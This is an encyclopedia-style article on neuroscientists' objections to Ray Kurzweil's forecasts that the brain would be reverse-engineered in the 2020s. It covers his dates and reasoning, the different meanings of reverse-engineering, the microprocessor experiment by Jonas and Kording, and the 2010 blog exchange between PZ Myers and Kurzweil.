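# Neuroscientists' objections to forecasts that the brain will soon be reverse-engineered

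## The forecasts and what they assumed about the brain

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technology changes too fast to foresee. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could design better machines than people can would set off an "intelligence explosion". The best-known forecaster of the singularity is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose companies built a reading machine for the blind, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. He has published predictions with specific dates since the 1980s.

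Kurzweil expected that in the 2020s scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain, working out how it functions by studying the finished organ. He expected engineers to use the findings to build machines with human-level ability. Many biologists and neuroscientists objected, some sharply. Most accepted that science could eventually explain the brain, but they denied that the figures Kurzweil cited, such as the size of the genome or the number of neurons, showed how hard this would be.

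### The dates

Kurzweil made the forecast in three books. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he relied mainly on the growth of computing speed. Scanning a brain and copying its circuits was only one of several ways to get the software. Another was to train large artificial neural networks to read, and then have them read the world's literature. The brain became central in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he promised a detailed understanding of how every region of it works within two decades. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he went further and proposed a theory that the whole outer layer of the brain uses one basic method to think.

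He gave more dates in interviews, including *'Human' machines* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1999) and *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), with the Fortune journalist O'Keefe. The 2045 date for the Singularity comes from the 2005 book, which MIT Libraries (2011) summarised. The milestones listed below include the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person.

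| Milestone | Forecast date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with the capacity of a human brain | about 2010 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| $1,000 computer with the same capacity | about 2020 | Kurzweil, 1999 |
| Scanners able to take in a whole brain | 2020 to 2025 | The Christian Science Monitor, 1999 |
| Software models of human intelligence | mid-2020s | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| Computer that passes the Turing test | end of the 2020s | Kurzweil, 2005 |
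| Functioning artificial brain | 2029 | O'Keefe, 2013 |
| The Singularity | 2045 | MIT Libraries, 2011 |

The date for reverse-engineering the brain varies the most of these. MIT Libraries gave 2029, though Kurzweil's 2005 book puts the software models some years earlier. The journalist Priya Ganapati reported a talk by Kurzweil in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* (2010), but the corrected text, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives 2030, two decades away instead of one. Most of the statements fit a reading in which scientists would know the brain's working principles by the middle or later 2020s and a machine built on them would match a person by 2029. Kurzweil kept the dates of the end of the 2020s and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

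### Neurons, synapses and cortex

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, most of which have a tiny gap that chemical messengers cross. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. If enough signals that raise the voltage arrive close together, it crosses a threshold and the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a thousandth of a second, which travels down the axon to the next synapses. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists think this is a main way the brain stores what it learns.

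The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In humans, nearly all of it is neocortex, which only mammals have and on which perception, memory and reasoning depend heavily. Kurzweil put the neocortex at about 80 percent of the human brain, but it contains well under half of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a smaller, very densely packed structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement.

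A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Ganapati gave figures of 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses for the cortex alone, or 10,000 synapses per neuron. Kurzweil assumed 100 trillion connections for the whole brain. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, and published estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

Differences of that size barely change the forecast. Kurzweil assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year, so the hardware would arrive one year later if the brain had twice as many connections, and ten years later if it needed a thousand times the computing power. This is one reason arguments about the raw counts seldom changed his mind, and why the critics who most weakened his case asked instead what the model of each neuron has to include and who knows how to write it.

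### From computing power to a thinking machine

Kurzweil gave a compact version of his reasoning in an essay, Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). With two links added from the 2005 book, the steps are these:

1. The computing power that $1,000 buys grows exponentially and will equal that of a human brain by about 2020.
2. Power alone does not make a machine intelligent. It also needs the right software.
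3. The brain already runs such software. Scanners, brain data and computer models of brain regions are all improving exponentially, so scientists will be able to extract it.
4. The software will therefore arrive soon after the hardware, by 2029.
5. A machine at the human level will quickly go beyond it, because electronic circuits are far faster than neurons and because machines can copy skills to one another.
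6. By the mid-2040s the computing power that the world adds each year will dwarf that of all human brains, and this is the Singularity.

The first step requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Kurzweil put at 20 million billion calculations per second (2 × 10¹⁶), based on regions that researchers had already simulated. A hundred trillion connections, each handling two hundred signals a second, would give the same number (10¹⁴ × 200). Ganapati reported a similar estimate by Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM, that simulating a human brain would take at least 36.8 petaflops (3.68 × 10¹⁶ operations per second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory. That is about fifteen bytes of memory for each of 220 trillion synapses. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rest on the assumption that synapses are simple and that little else in the cell needs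 to be represented.

Nobody in the dispute contested the second step. Kurzweil himself insisted that processing power was necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines. He and the neuroscientists disagreed about the third and fourth steps, which he defended by citing the Human Genome Project. When scientists first proposed that project, the sequencing methods of the day would have needed thousands of years to finish it, but sequencing capacity then doubled every year and the project ended on time in 2003. He expected brain mapping to speed up in the same way. Researchers had already modelled parts of the auditory system, the visual system and the cerebellum, and he considered these models early progress towards a full map.

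AI Impacts, a research group that studies predictions about AI, reconstructed the 2005 book's argument with page references in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil offered evidence that the tools and data were growing exponentially, and he held that models follow soon after. But he did not measure the growth of understanding in years or compare it with the growth of hardware, so his evidence does not show that the software would be ready in time. AI Impacts considered the speed of that understanding the key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators.

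The sixth step relies on the study of the brain only for the estimate of its capacity. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power in the mid-2040s. If the world spends 10¹² dollars a year on computing, it makes 10⁹ such purchases, and the year's new machines perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total. Kurzweil placed the Singularity at that point rather than in the early 2030s, when a year's new machines would equal the human total. AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold excess should mark the Singularity, and the choice does look arbitrary. An objection about slow progress in neuroscience therefore applies first to the 2029 forecast. It applies to the 2045 forecast only because the hardware would need software to run.

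Kurzweil was less clear about whether understanding the brain comes before copying it or after. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he said that people would come to understand intelligence by engineering an emulation of the brain. The New Atlantis's correspondent (2009) doubted this and asked whether copying something at a very low level must reveal its higher-level structure. In 2010, Kurzweil said that the aim was to find the brain's principles of operation, not necessarily to build a grand simulation.

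### Four supports for an early date

Four claims made it seem feasible to reverse-engineer the brain in the 2020s. First, the human genome, which contains the brain's initial design, compresses to about 50 million bytes. Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain, or roughly a million lines of code. Second, the brain has a finite number of neurons and connections, so one can estimate the computing power needed to match them. Third, the neocortex repeats one small module, a pattern recognizer of about 100 neurons, some 300 million times, so understanding the module would explain most of how the neocortex works. Fourth, the tools for studying the brain improve exponentially, with the resolution of brain scans and the amount of brain data doubling every year.

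The arguments from the genome and from the modules are both meant to show that the brain is simpler than it looks. Kurzweil compared it to the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless detail at every magnification that a computer draws by repeating one short formula. He distinguished true complexity of design from apparent complexity, and thought the brain had much more of the second. The comparison explains what he meant, but it isn't evidence that the cortex has a short formula. He knew that many specialists disagreed, and told O'Keefe that his single algorithm "runs counter to the spirit of a lot of neuroscience", where researchers commonly suppose that different regions compute in different ways.

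Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code covers the brain's innate design, the structure it has before it learns from experience, and not the contents of an adult mind. In an interview about his 2012 book, Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he said that a simulated neocortex would need an education and would behave like a newborn without one.

### Who took part

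Some neuroscientists were sympathetic to the forecasts. Terry Sejnowski, who heads the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, told Ganapati that reverse-engineering the brain was within reach and agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. Steven Novella, a clinical neurologist at Yale, wrote his blog post *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008) after a National Academy of Engineering panel that included Kurzweil listed the task among the century's great challenges. Novella thought success before 2100 was highly likely. He trusted the hardware forecast more than the software forecast, because a conceptual obstacle can delay research for an unknown time. But even if the work took 42 years instead of Kurzweil's 21, he reasoned, it would be done by 2050.

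The neuroscientist David Linden of Johns Hopkins University, who studies the cellular basis of memory, argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the growth of data for the growth of understanding. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who builds mathematical models of the cortex, thinks that uploading, or copying a particular person's brain into a computer with memories and character intact, is extremely far off. Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University, known for connecting monkeys' brains to robotic arms, took the most radical position, denying that any digital computer could reproduce a brain.

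Other prominent critics came from outside neuroscience. PZ Myers, whose attack on the genome argument began a public quarrel in 2010, is a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris. He studies how embryos form, the process that leads from genome to brain. Paul Allen co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain science institute, but was not a scientist. With the computer scientist Mark Greaves, he argued for a "complexity brake", the claim that each advance in understanding the mind exposes more complexity and slows the next.

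Henry Markram was both a neuroscientist and a forecaster. He had spent years recording from the cells of rat cortex, and in 2009 he promised a simulated human brain within ten years, an earlier date than Kurzweil's. When Modha's group at IBM claimed that same year to have simulated a cortex on the scale of a cat's, he denounced the claim as a hoax.

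## Three meanings of reverse-engineering the brain

Kurzweil, Markram and Modha all said they wanted to reverse-engineer the brain, but the phrase covers at least three goals. One is to understand the principles by which the brain works. Another is to simulate its parts in a computer. A third is to build something that performs the brain's functions, by whatever means. Achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others, and people on both sides of the dispute often used the phrase to mean different goals.

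### Understanding, simulating and building

Scientists understand a brain function when they can explain how the brain performs it far more briefly than by listing the activity of every cell, and can use the explanation to predict the results of new experiments. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example from vision. A series of visual areas gradually "untangles" the activity that different objects produce, so that views of one cup from many angles end up grouped together and apart from views of a shoe. Experimenters can test what this explanation predicts, although it is not a quantitative model that someone could run on a computer or use to recognise a cup.

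A simulation succeeds when it reproduces the features its makers chose. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952, for example, reproduce the voltage of a single neuron very accurately as it fires. A modeller can link thousands of such neurons and get realistic spikes without knowing what the cells compute. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (Krauss and Schilling, 2020) therefore treats these equations as a description of the brain's hardware, not its methods. The most demanding kind of simulation is whole-brain emulation, which models a particular brain faithfully enough to produce the same behaviour from the same causes.

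A built device succeeds if it does its job. Granger (2017) points out in *How Brains Are Built* that although nobody can fully simulate a kidney, artificial kidneys made of quite different materials keep patients alive. Cochlear implants, which replace part of the inner ear, have restored hearing to more than 100,000 people. Engineers used knowledge of the organ to build both devices, but some machines need no such knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, and today's language models work although their makers cannot fully explain how.

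Some scientists doubt that these goals can be separated. Granger and others cite the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create, and Markram's Blue Brain project was based on a similar hope of understanding the brain by building it. But Feynman's remark doesn't imply that people understand whatever they can create, as Deep Blue and the language models show. The remark is also too strict as a general rule, since William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than three centuries before anyone built a machine that could stand in for it.

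### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed a way to sort explanations of this kind in his book *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels:

- The **computational** level is the problem that the system solves.
- The **algorithmic** level is the procedure it follows and the form in which it represents information.
- The **implementational** level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

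Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition. The procedure is to add the digits from right to left and carry when a column passes nine. The machinery may be toothed wheels or electronic circuits, and someone who knew every wheel might still not realise that the machine adds.

A simulation of neurons starts at the implementational level and may never reach the algorithmic or computational level. A machine that replaces a brain function has to match the brain only at the computational level. Most of what neuroscientists call understanding lies in between, at the algorithmic level. Marr did not think anyone could reach that understanding by studying the parts alone. Pocket's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners* quotes his comparison of explaining perception through neurons to explaining "a bird's flight by studying only feathers".

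### The aeroplane comparison

Kurzweil also liked to compare the brain to flight. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath it, which by Bernoulli's principle lowers the pressure above the wing and lifts it. Kurzweil said engineers had created aviation by amplifying this subtle effect. He expected them to amplify the brain's principles too, once scientists had found them, without needing to copy neurons, just as airliners don't need feathers.

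The comparison shows that people can build a machine to perform a natural function without simulating the animal that performs it, but it gives much less support to Kurzweil's claim that the principles would come from studying the brain. Daniel Bernoulli published his principle in 1738 after studying the flow of liquids, not birds, and the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903. They chose their wing shapes from measurements in a home-made wind tunnel, while mathematicians were still working out the modern theory of lift. Watching birds helped them mainly with steering. Bernoulli's principle also only partly explains lift, because it doesn't account for why the air above the wing moves faster. The history of flight suggests that engineers may succeed before the theory is complete. If so, they could build intelligent machines before neuroscientists understand the brain, and progress in neuroscience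 could not be used to predict when.

Aircraft builders also had the advantage that they could measure lift and knew how much they needed. Granger notes that engineers had no such specification even for recognising speech. They could tell that their automatic telephone operators fell short only by comparing them with human operators, who did better.

### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists can test how well their usual methods uncover the principles of a complicated system by trying them on a machine that engineers already understand. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) did this as a thought experiment. Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells destroy themselves, a field that published about 10,000 papers a year and seemed to grow more confusing as facts accumulated. He imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components.

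The biologists would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher would find that removing one wire stopped the music. The wire would lead to the aerial, which the field would name the Most Important Component. A rival would then discover a second aerial and name it the Really Important Component. Eventually the biologists would have a complete catalogue of parts and connections. They could repair the radio if one part had visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because the fault would not show in the parts' appearance or wiring. A repairman could fix it because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits, in which they recognise familiar units such as amplifiers. Lazebnik expected colleagues to answer that cells are too complex for such methods, and he replied that an approach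 that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned the idea into an experiment. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I computer and the Atari game console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, and the wires between them. This gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The other team had also used its map of the chip to write a simulator that could run old video games.

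Jonas and Kording chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded ten seconds of each game as it started up. They could observe and alter every transistor, and they knew what a good explanation of the chip would include. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the sums with circuits called adders, which consist of simpler logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether any led towards this explanation.

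An algorithm that groups parts by their connections found several "types" of transistor in one region of the chip, including a group that stores values between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mix of local and distant wiring.

**Removing parts.** Neuroscientists study damaged brains to learn what each region does. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. Those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders and have no special connection with any game, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading.

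**Tuning curves.** A tuning curve plots how strongly a cell responds as some feature of the outside world changes. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and compared the spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. None of the five they examined as examples directly helped set the pixel's brightness.

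**Correlations.** In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs switched almost independently, yet the group showed patterns that independent switching would not produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in living neurons and often treat it as a clue to how the cells cooperate. In the chip, it did not help explain what the patterns were for.

Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the average activity of many cells. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over small areas of the chip, they saw rhythms much like those of a brain. These rhythms differed from area to area and were by-products of the computation.

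**Tests of influence.** Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of the chip's arithmetic. But it missed the reverse influence when the chip was running Pitfall, and it wrongly linked two independent parts of the decoder when the chip was running Donkey Kong.

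The last method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

All of these methods found regularities, many strikingly similar to published findings about brains. None of them revealed the adders or the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have helped without better theories and experiments. They could have searched for the adders if they had known that the chip contained them.

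Jonas and Kording had a working duplicate of the chip from the beginning but could not use it to explain how the chip worked. Their experiment is the clearest example of simulation without understanding. Some readers took the study to be about copying, and Communications of the ACM reported the conclusion that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics". The experiment is weaker evidence about how hard a brain would be to simulate, because every transistor responds in the same known way, whereas neurons vary and a wiring map does not record how each one responds.

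### Objections to the chip study

Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, where some of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terry Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip runs any program on fixed hardware, he said, but in the brain "the software is the hardware". He saw no reason to expect methods developed for an evolved organ to work on a designed chip.

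Jonas and Kording accepted most of these differences, but argued that many of them should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can reach every part of it. This is a good answer on size and noise, but a less convincing one on specialisation. If brain regions are more specialised than areas of a chip, then researchers will learn more from tuning curves and damage in a brain, and Jonas and Kording conceded that this might be so. Neuroscientists also try to design tasks that involve one mental operation at a time, whereas a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording would have learned more from the removal experiment if the chip had been repeating a single sum. They also left some methods untried, as Medical Xpress (2017)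 noted. Their results show that several common methods can fail even with perfect data, but do not show that neuroscience cannot explain the brain.

Lindsay proposed artificial neural networks as a fairer test, because they resemble brains more closely than a chip does and experimenters can still observe and alter every part. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay counts this as an advantage, since researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it. With a trained network, they would have to form an explanation and check it by changing the network. The warning about tuning curves already has support from networks as well as the chip. In several studies, the sharpness of individual units' tuning mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and strongly tuned units sometimes went with worse performance.

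In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) also studied the 6502 chip. They disturbed transistors one at a time to establish which ones affect which others. They then trained a neural network on pairs from one half of the chip and tested whether it could identify causes in the other half from recordings alone. It did significantly better than Granger causality and other human-designed methods. But it needed many known examples of cause and effect for training, which nobody has for most of the human brain. Even a perfect list of influences would not establish what the circuit computes.

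### Whether the brain comes apart like a machine

Engineers who reverse-engineer a chip know that its designers built it from standard modules. Researchers know little about what the modules of even a fly's brain might be, according to *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024). That study used a computer to group similar neurons and identify 17 candidate modules. Nobody knows whether the brain has a chip-like hierarchy of modules at all, according to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*

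The computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen of the University of Leipzig thinks it does not. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, sets out the method that he believes projects like Markram's and Modha's follow:

1. Choose a mental ability.
2. Divide it into simpler functions, and divide the cortex into anatomical parts.
3. Match each function to a part.
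4. Build models of the parts and connect them to reproduce the ability.

The method assumes what the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact only weakly with one another, so a scientist can study each part alone and then combine the results.

Schierwagen's first argument is empirical. The method relied on the idea that the cortex repeats one standard circuit, but anatomists found that the number and types of neurons differ between areas and species, and nobody has found a circuit that computes the same basic function everywhere. A single function may involve many scattered regions, each of which may also serve other functions. Different internal arrangements can also produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not reveal which arrangement produced it. These points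 count against Kurzweil's claim that the neocortex repeats one small module, although areas with different cells could still share a method of learning.

Schierwagen's second argument is that reverse-engineering the brain must fail in principle. He relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that some systems lose their essential nature when taken apart and that no computer model can fully capture them. Schierwagen puts the brain in this class because it is complex and integrated, but he doesn't show that strong interaction between parts is enough to qualify a system. The parts of the atmosphere also interact strongly, yet meteorologists simulate it well enough to forecast the weather. Schierwagen's evidence makes a module-by-module explanation of the brain less likely, but it doesn't rule out every explanation or simulation.

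### A formal definition

Lazebnik had complained that biologists lacked a precise language. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) tried to define "reverse engineering" precisely, starting from Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a radio can fix it. In their definition, a circuit is a network of nodes, each of which computes a simple function at each time step. An intervention changes the function of one node at one time step. To have reverse-engineered the circuit, a person must be able to write a short program that takes a desired behaviour as input and returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce it.

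The limit on the program's length rules out storing a simulation of the whole circuit and trying every change. The requirement to find the smallest set rules out swapping the circuit for a new device. The definition therefore covers understanding but not simulation or replacement. It is also useful to doctors who treat addiction or depression with implanted electrodes, because they want to know the least they must change.

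Gurushankar and Grover proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve it for every circuit. They used Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Their proof does not rule out understanding the brain, because particular cases can still be solvable. They worked out solutions for several, including a toy version of the brain's reward system.

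### What Kurzweil proposed

In their 2011 essay against Kurzweil, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described three possible sources for the software of a human-level machine. AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists them as understanding the brain scientifically in detail, duplicating brains, and creating something equivalent from scratch. These correspond closely to understanding, simulating and building. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of them to produce the software by 2045.

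Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he had parodied. In Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, where "ems" are emulated brains, the economist Robin Hanson singled out a passage in which Kurzweil wrote that it was "not my proposal to simulate an entire brain 'bottom up' without understanding" how it processes information. Kurzweil wanted researchers first to learn in detail how each type of neuron works, then to find out how the brain's functional modules connect, and then to use the methods they discovered to speed up work on AI.

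Other people did defend copying without understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanners make it possible to simulate systems that nobody understands. Hanson also favoured emulation, because he expected scientists to take a very long time to work out how the brain is organised. Many critics attributed this view to Kurzweil, partly because of his 2009 remark about engineering an emulation. Hanson's readers disagreed about whether Kurzweil's position had changed. One recalled that Kurzweil's books had always put AI before whole-brain emulation, while another thought he had toned down his talk of brain scanning since 2007.

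The objection that a simulation is not an explanation therefore does not apply to the plan that Kurzweil defended in 2011. But that plan is harder to forecast than emulation. Someone who only wants to copy a brain can cite better scanners and faster computers as progress, though the copy would still need accurate models of the cells. Kurzweil needed scientists to explain what the scans showed. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a far simpler machine and still could not explain it with standard methods.

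## The 2010 exchange between PZ Myers and Ray Kurzweil

The best-known quarrel over Kurzweil's forecast took place on blogs over about a week in August 2010. It began with a news report that gave the wrong date, and much of Myers's first attack criticized a plan that Kurzweil had not proposed. Myers's follow-up a few days later was shorter and made a stronger case against the forecast.

### The talk and the Wired report

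Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on the weekend of 14 and 15 August. Ganapati, who covered the talk for Wired, reported that Kurzweil complained that critics thought the brain "too complicated, too magical" for anyone to emulate. Kurzweil answered them by calculating from the size of the genome that a million lines of code could hold the brain's design.

Kurzweil had already used this argument in a June talk. According to notes published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said the science journalist John Horgan had claimed that a simulated brain would need a quadrillion lines of code. Kurzweil replied that the genome encodes everything in the brain and is far smaller, and asked where all those lines could be. In that talk he put the program at half a million lines at most. Horgan did use the number in a 2010 Scientific American post, *Artificial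 brains are imminent...not!*, but as the number of operations the brain might perform each second, not the length of a program. The June talk shows that Kurzweil was using the genome to argue that the program need not be enormous, not to explain how to write it.

Readers of Ganapati's article could easily miss this. It opened by claiming that scientists might reverse-engineer the brain "so we can simulate it" in only a decade, and Gizmodo republished it with 2020 in the headline. Wired corrected the date quickly. On 17 August, the science writer John Rennie's *How to Build a Brain Wrong* (2010) already quoted the article as saying "two decades", and a discussion on the website MetaFilter, *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), gave the date as 2030 when it linked to the article early the next morning. Gizmodo did not change its headline, and it repeated the 2020 date when it reposted Myers's criticism.

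Ganapati also reported that Terry Sejnowski agreed with the million-line figure, but did not quote him, so it is hard to know how much Sejnowski was endorsing. In April, Sejnowski had written *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* for Scientific American. There he called the goal "increasingly plausible" but gave no line count, and he warned that the details of real neurons are almost endless and that many are unknown.

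At the Summit, Sejnowski debated Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist who spent half an hour explaining how a single cell works and asked how engineers could model a machine on something they did not understand. A correspondent for SmartData Collective wrote that Sejnowski also found the complexity daunting, but expected incomplete models to show researchers which pieces were missing. Sejnowski shared Kurzweil's optimism, but in both places he based it on faster computers and gradual modelling rather than on the genome.

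### Myers's first post

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers took Kurzweil to mean that programmers would simulate all the brain's functions within a decade. He called the statement that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". In his account, the genome holds a set of molecular tools and switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells influence one another during development. Starting from the genome would therefore require simulating all of that development, and biologists understood only a tiny part of it. They could not yet even predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, which Myers considered an essential first step.

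To show the scale of the problem, Myers picked two brain proteins at random from a public database. RHEB, a chain of 184 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), activates one cluster of proteins that helps the cell make new protein and inhibits another cluster. Biologists discovered this by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effect on the others. FABP7 has 132 amino acids and binds fatty acids. Experiments on mice showed that certain cells in the developing brain switch on its gene only if another protein can attach to a particular site on the DNA. Mice that lack two receptors, proteins that pick up signals from outside the cell, also make much less FABP7 in the forebrain. Biologists could not have deduced these findings from the sequences alone.

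Myers estimated that Kurzweil's method would compress the code for RHEB to about 12 bytes and the code for FABP7 to 8, which makes Kurzweil's million lines of code sound ridiculous. Before compression, the code for RHEB takes up 138 bytes, because three DNA letters code for each amino acid and each letter takes two bits. Myers's estimates were not quite fair, because the parts of the genome that code for proteins contain few long repeats. They would shrink much less than the genome as a whole, which Kurzweil expected to compress sixteenfold because so much of it is repetitive.

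Myers also concluded that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works. This does not follow from his examples. One reader on MetaFilter asked why a simulation needed proteins at all, if idealised neurons exchanging idealised signals would be enough. In a note to readers who had objected, Myers soon conceded that a simulator need not imitate every protein, and said he saw no obstacle in principle to replicating the brain artificially. He still thought the simulator's makers would have to understand how the molecules work. Horgan had a stronger version of the objection, that modellers do not know what to put into a simulation and what to leave out. They may well be able to leave out RHEB, but they would have to establish that by experiment.

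### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied on 20 August that the date had been misreported and that Myers had misunderstood his point about the genome, which he had mentioned "in a completely different context."

| | What Myers took him to claim | What Kurzweil said he had claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Software that simulates all the brain's functions | An understanding of the brain's basic principles of operation |
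| Date | Within one decade | Within two decades |
| Role of the genome | The material from which to derive the brain | A limit on how complex the brain is before it learns from its environment |

Kurzweil's version fits the record better. Ganapati's article included his remark that the aim was not necessarily "a grand simulation", which Myers ignored. But Kurzweil was partly responsible for the confusion. In both the June notes and Ganapati's article, he places the brain's design in the genome without mentioning the development that leads from genome to brain. Rennie had the correct date and still objected to the genome argument for the same reasons as Myers, so an accurate headline would not have prevented the dispute.

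Kurzweil also argued from repetition in the brain's structure. He wrote that the cerebellum contains a module of four types of neuron that is repeated about ten billion times, and that the cortex has a more complicated module that is repeated about a billion times. (In his 2012 book, he lowered the number for the cortex to 300 million.) He thought that much of the further information in the wiring between modules was repetitive too.

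### Myers's four counterarguments

Myers replied on 21 August, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, that he did not care about the date and had never made an issue of it. This was not quite true, since his first post had opened with the ten-year claim, and in his note to readers he had called the timeline absurd and said that nobody who knew the field expected to understand the brain within ten years. The first commenter on the new post pointed out that Markram, who knew the field, was promising to simulate a human brain in that time.

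Myers now acknowledged that Kurzweil did not plan to derive the brain from the genome. With that settled, most of the first post no longer applied to Kurzweil, including the passages on protein folding, RHEB and FABP7. Myers set out four counterarguments that he said Kurzweil had not addressed:

1. **The argument that the brain is simple is flawed.** Myers compared it to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that all the software that runs on it must be simple. This objection survives the correction, because Kurzweil still used the genome to limit the brain's complexity. Whether it succeeds depends on how much information development and experience add.
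2. **Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists know about the brain.** This survives in full. A forecast for twenty years ahead needs a starting point as much as a forecast for ten.
3. **Calling progress "exponential" does not show that it will be fast enough.** Myers noted that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but will not make anyone a millionaire in twenty years. This survives for the growth of understanding. Kurzweil did give a rate for brain data, the yearly doubling that AI Impacts quotes, which would turn the penny into roughly $10,000.
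4. **Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would do the reverse-engineering.** This mostly fails, because his 2005 book had proposed to scan the brain and model it region by region. Myers had good reason to doubt that the method would work in time, but not to say that there was none.

Myers recommended a combination of physiology, molecular biology, genetics and the study of development, and expected "a long hard slog" in each. He also objected to the argument from repetition. Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, share a recognisable form, but no two have the same branches and connections, and the genome does not specify these differences. A cortex made of identical copies would not work, he wrote, and would certainly not be Ray Kurzweil's. These differences are a serious difficulty for uploading, which has to preserve what is particular to one person. They matter less for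 finding principles of operation, which all healthy human brains presumably share.

### Novella's assessment

Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist, weighed both sides in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* on 23 August 2010. His view was closer to Myers's, but he thought Myers had been too harsh.

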